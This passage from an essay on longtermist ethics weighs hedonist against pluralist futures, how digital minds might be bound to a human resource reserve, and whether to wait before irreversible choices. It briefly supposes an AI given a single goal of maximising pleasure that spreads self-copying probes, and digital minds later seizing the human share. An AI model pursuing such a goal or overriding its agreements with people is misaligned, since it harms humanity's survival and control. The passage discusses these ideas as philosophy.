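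The agent that acts must also have doubts. If programmers give an AI the single goal of maximizing pleasure, their own uncertainty won't restrain it. And if many hedonists share power, one who has no doubts could matter more than the rest, since that person could launch a self-copying probe that spreads without anyone else's help.

### Keeping the agreement

A hedonist who has agreed to a 1 per cent reserve can still gain by taking it later. Shulman and Bostrom consider preventing this a greater challenge than describing a future that is good for both sides. Humans would have to rely on an agreement with digital minds that outnumber and outpace them. Once super-beneficiaries exist, a simple utilitarian will also say we should give them all our resources, even if humanity perishes.

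One solution they discuss is to create a large majority of happy digital minds that want to preserve the agreement and will design their successors to want the same. They defend the human share by comparing it to the support societies give to minorities with expensive needs, such as elderly and disabled people. But they also ask whether it is wrong to engineer minds to consent. Many people would object to parents genetically engineering a child to accept a smaller share. A pluralist who values freedom should find this solution uncomfortable, because the preserve would depend on loyalties that someone else chose for the digital minds.

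### Waiting before irreversible choices

People can still turn a galaxy into hedonium later if an agent leaves it alone now, but nobody can bring back the people living there if the agent destroys them by converting it. Someone unsure whether hedonism or pluralism is true therefore has a reason to wait, since they might learn which is true, find a hybrid good or discover what pleasure requires.

In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, one participant favours pausing AI development now, partly to work out how to make AI systems competent at moral philosophy before people rely on their advice. Another tentatively prefers an international pause in two years to one now, because more capable AI could help with the work and might make the pause ten times as useful. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* similarly warns that space treaties written today could be worse than those a superintelligent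 AI would help us write.

Reflection might not bring the two sides together, however. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare people to walkers who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions. They are still close after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Delay can also make a deal harder. Forethought points out that people who are easy to satisfy now may, once they are very rich, value resources in proportion to how much they have. This is a reason to agree early on how to divide the resources, even if both sides wait before using them.

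How much is lost by waiting depends on the theory. Suppose the stars will supply energy for ten billion years, whether or not anyone uses it. A hedonist who values pleasure in proportion to its amount loses a hundred-millionth of the total by waiting a century. The wait is worthwhile if it improves the chance of choosing correctly by more than about one in a hundred million. But if the Milky Way alone could support Haggstrom's 10⁴⁵ happy beings, the loss there equals the happiness of 10³⁷ of them. A pluralist whose value is proportional to resources loses the same fraction.

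An easily satisfied pluralist loses almost nothing in the long run by waiting, because a slightly smaller share of the universe would still be nearly as good. On this view, delay mainly harms people alive today, who may die before they can benefit from the technology. For a negative utilitarian, the harm is the suffering that continues in the meantime. Neither harm is a reason to hurry the conversion of galaxies, because people can cure diseases and relieve pain without ruling out the other side's future.
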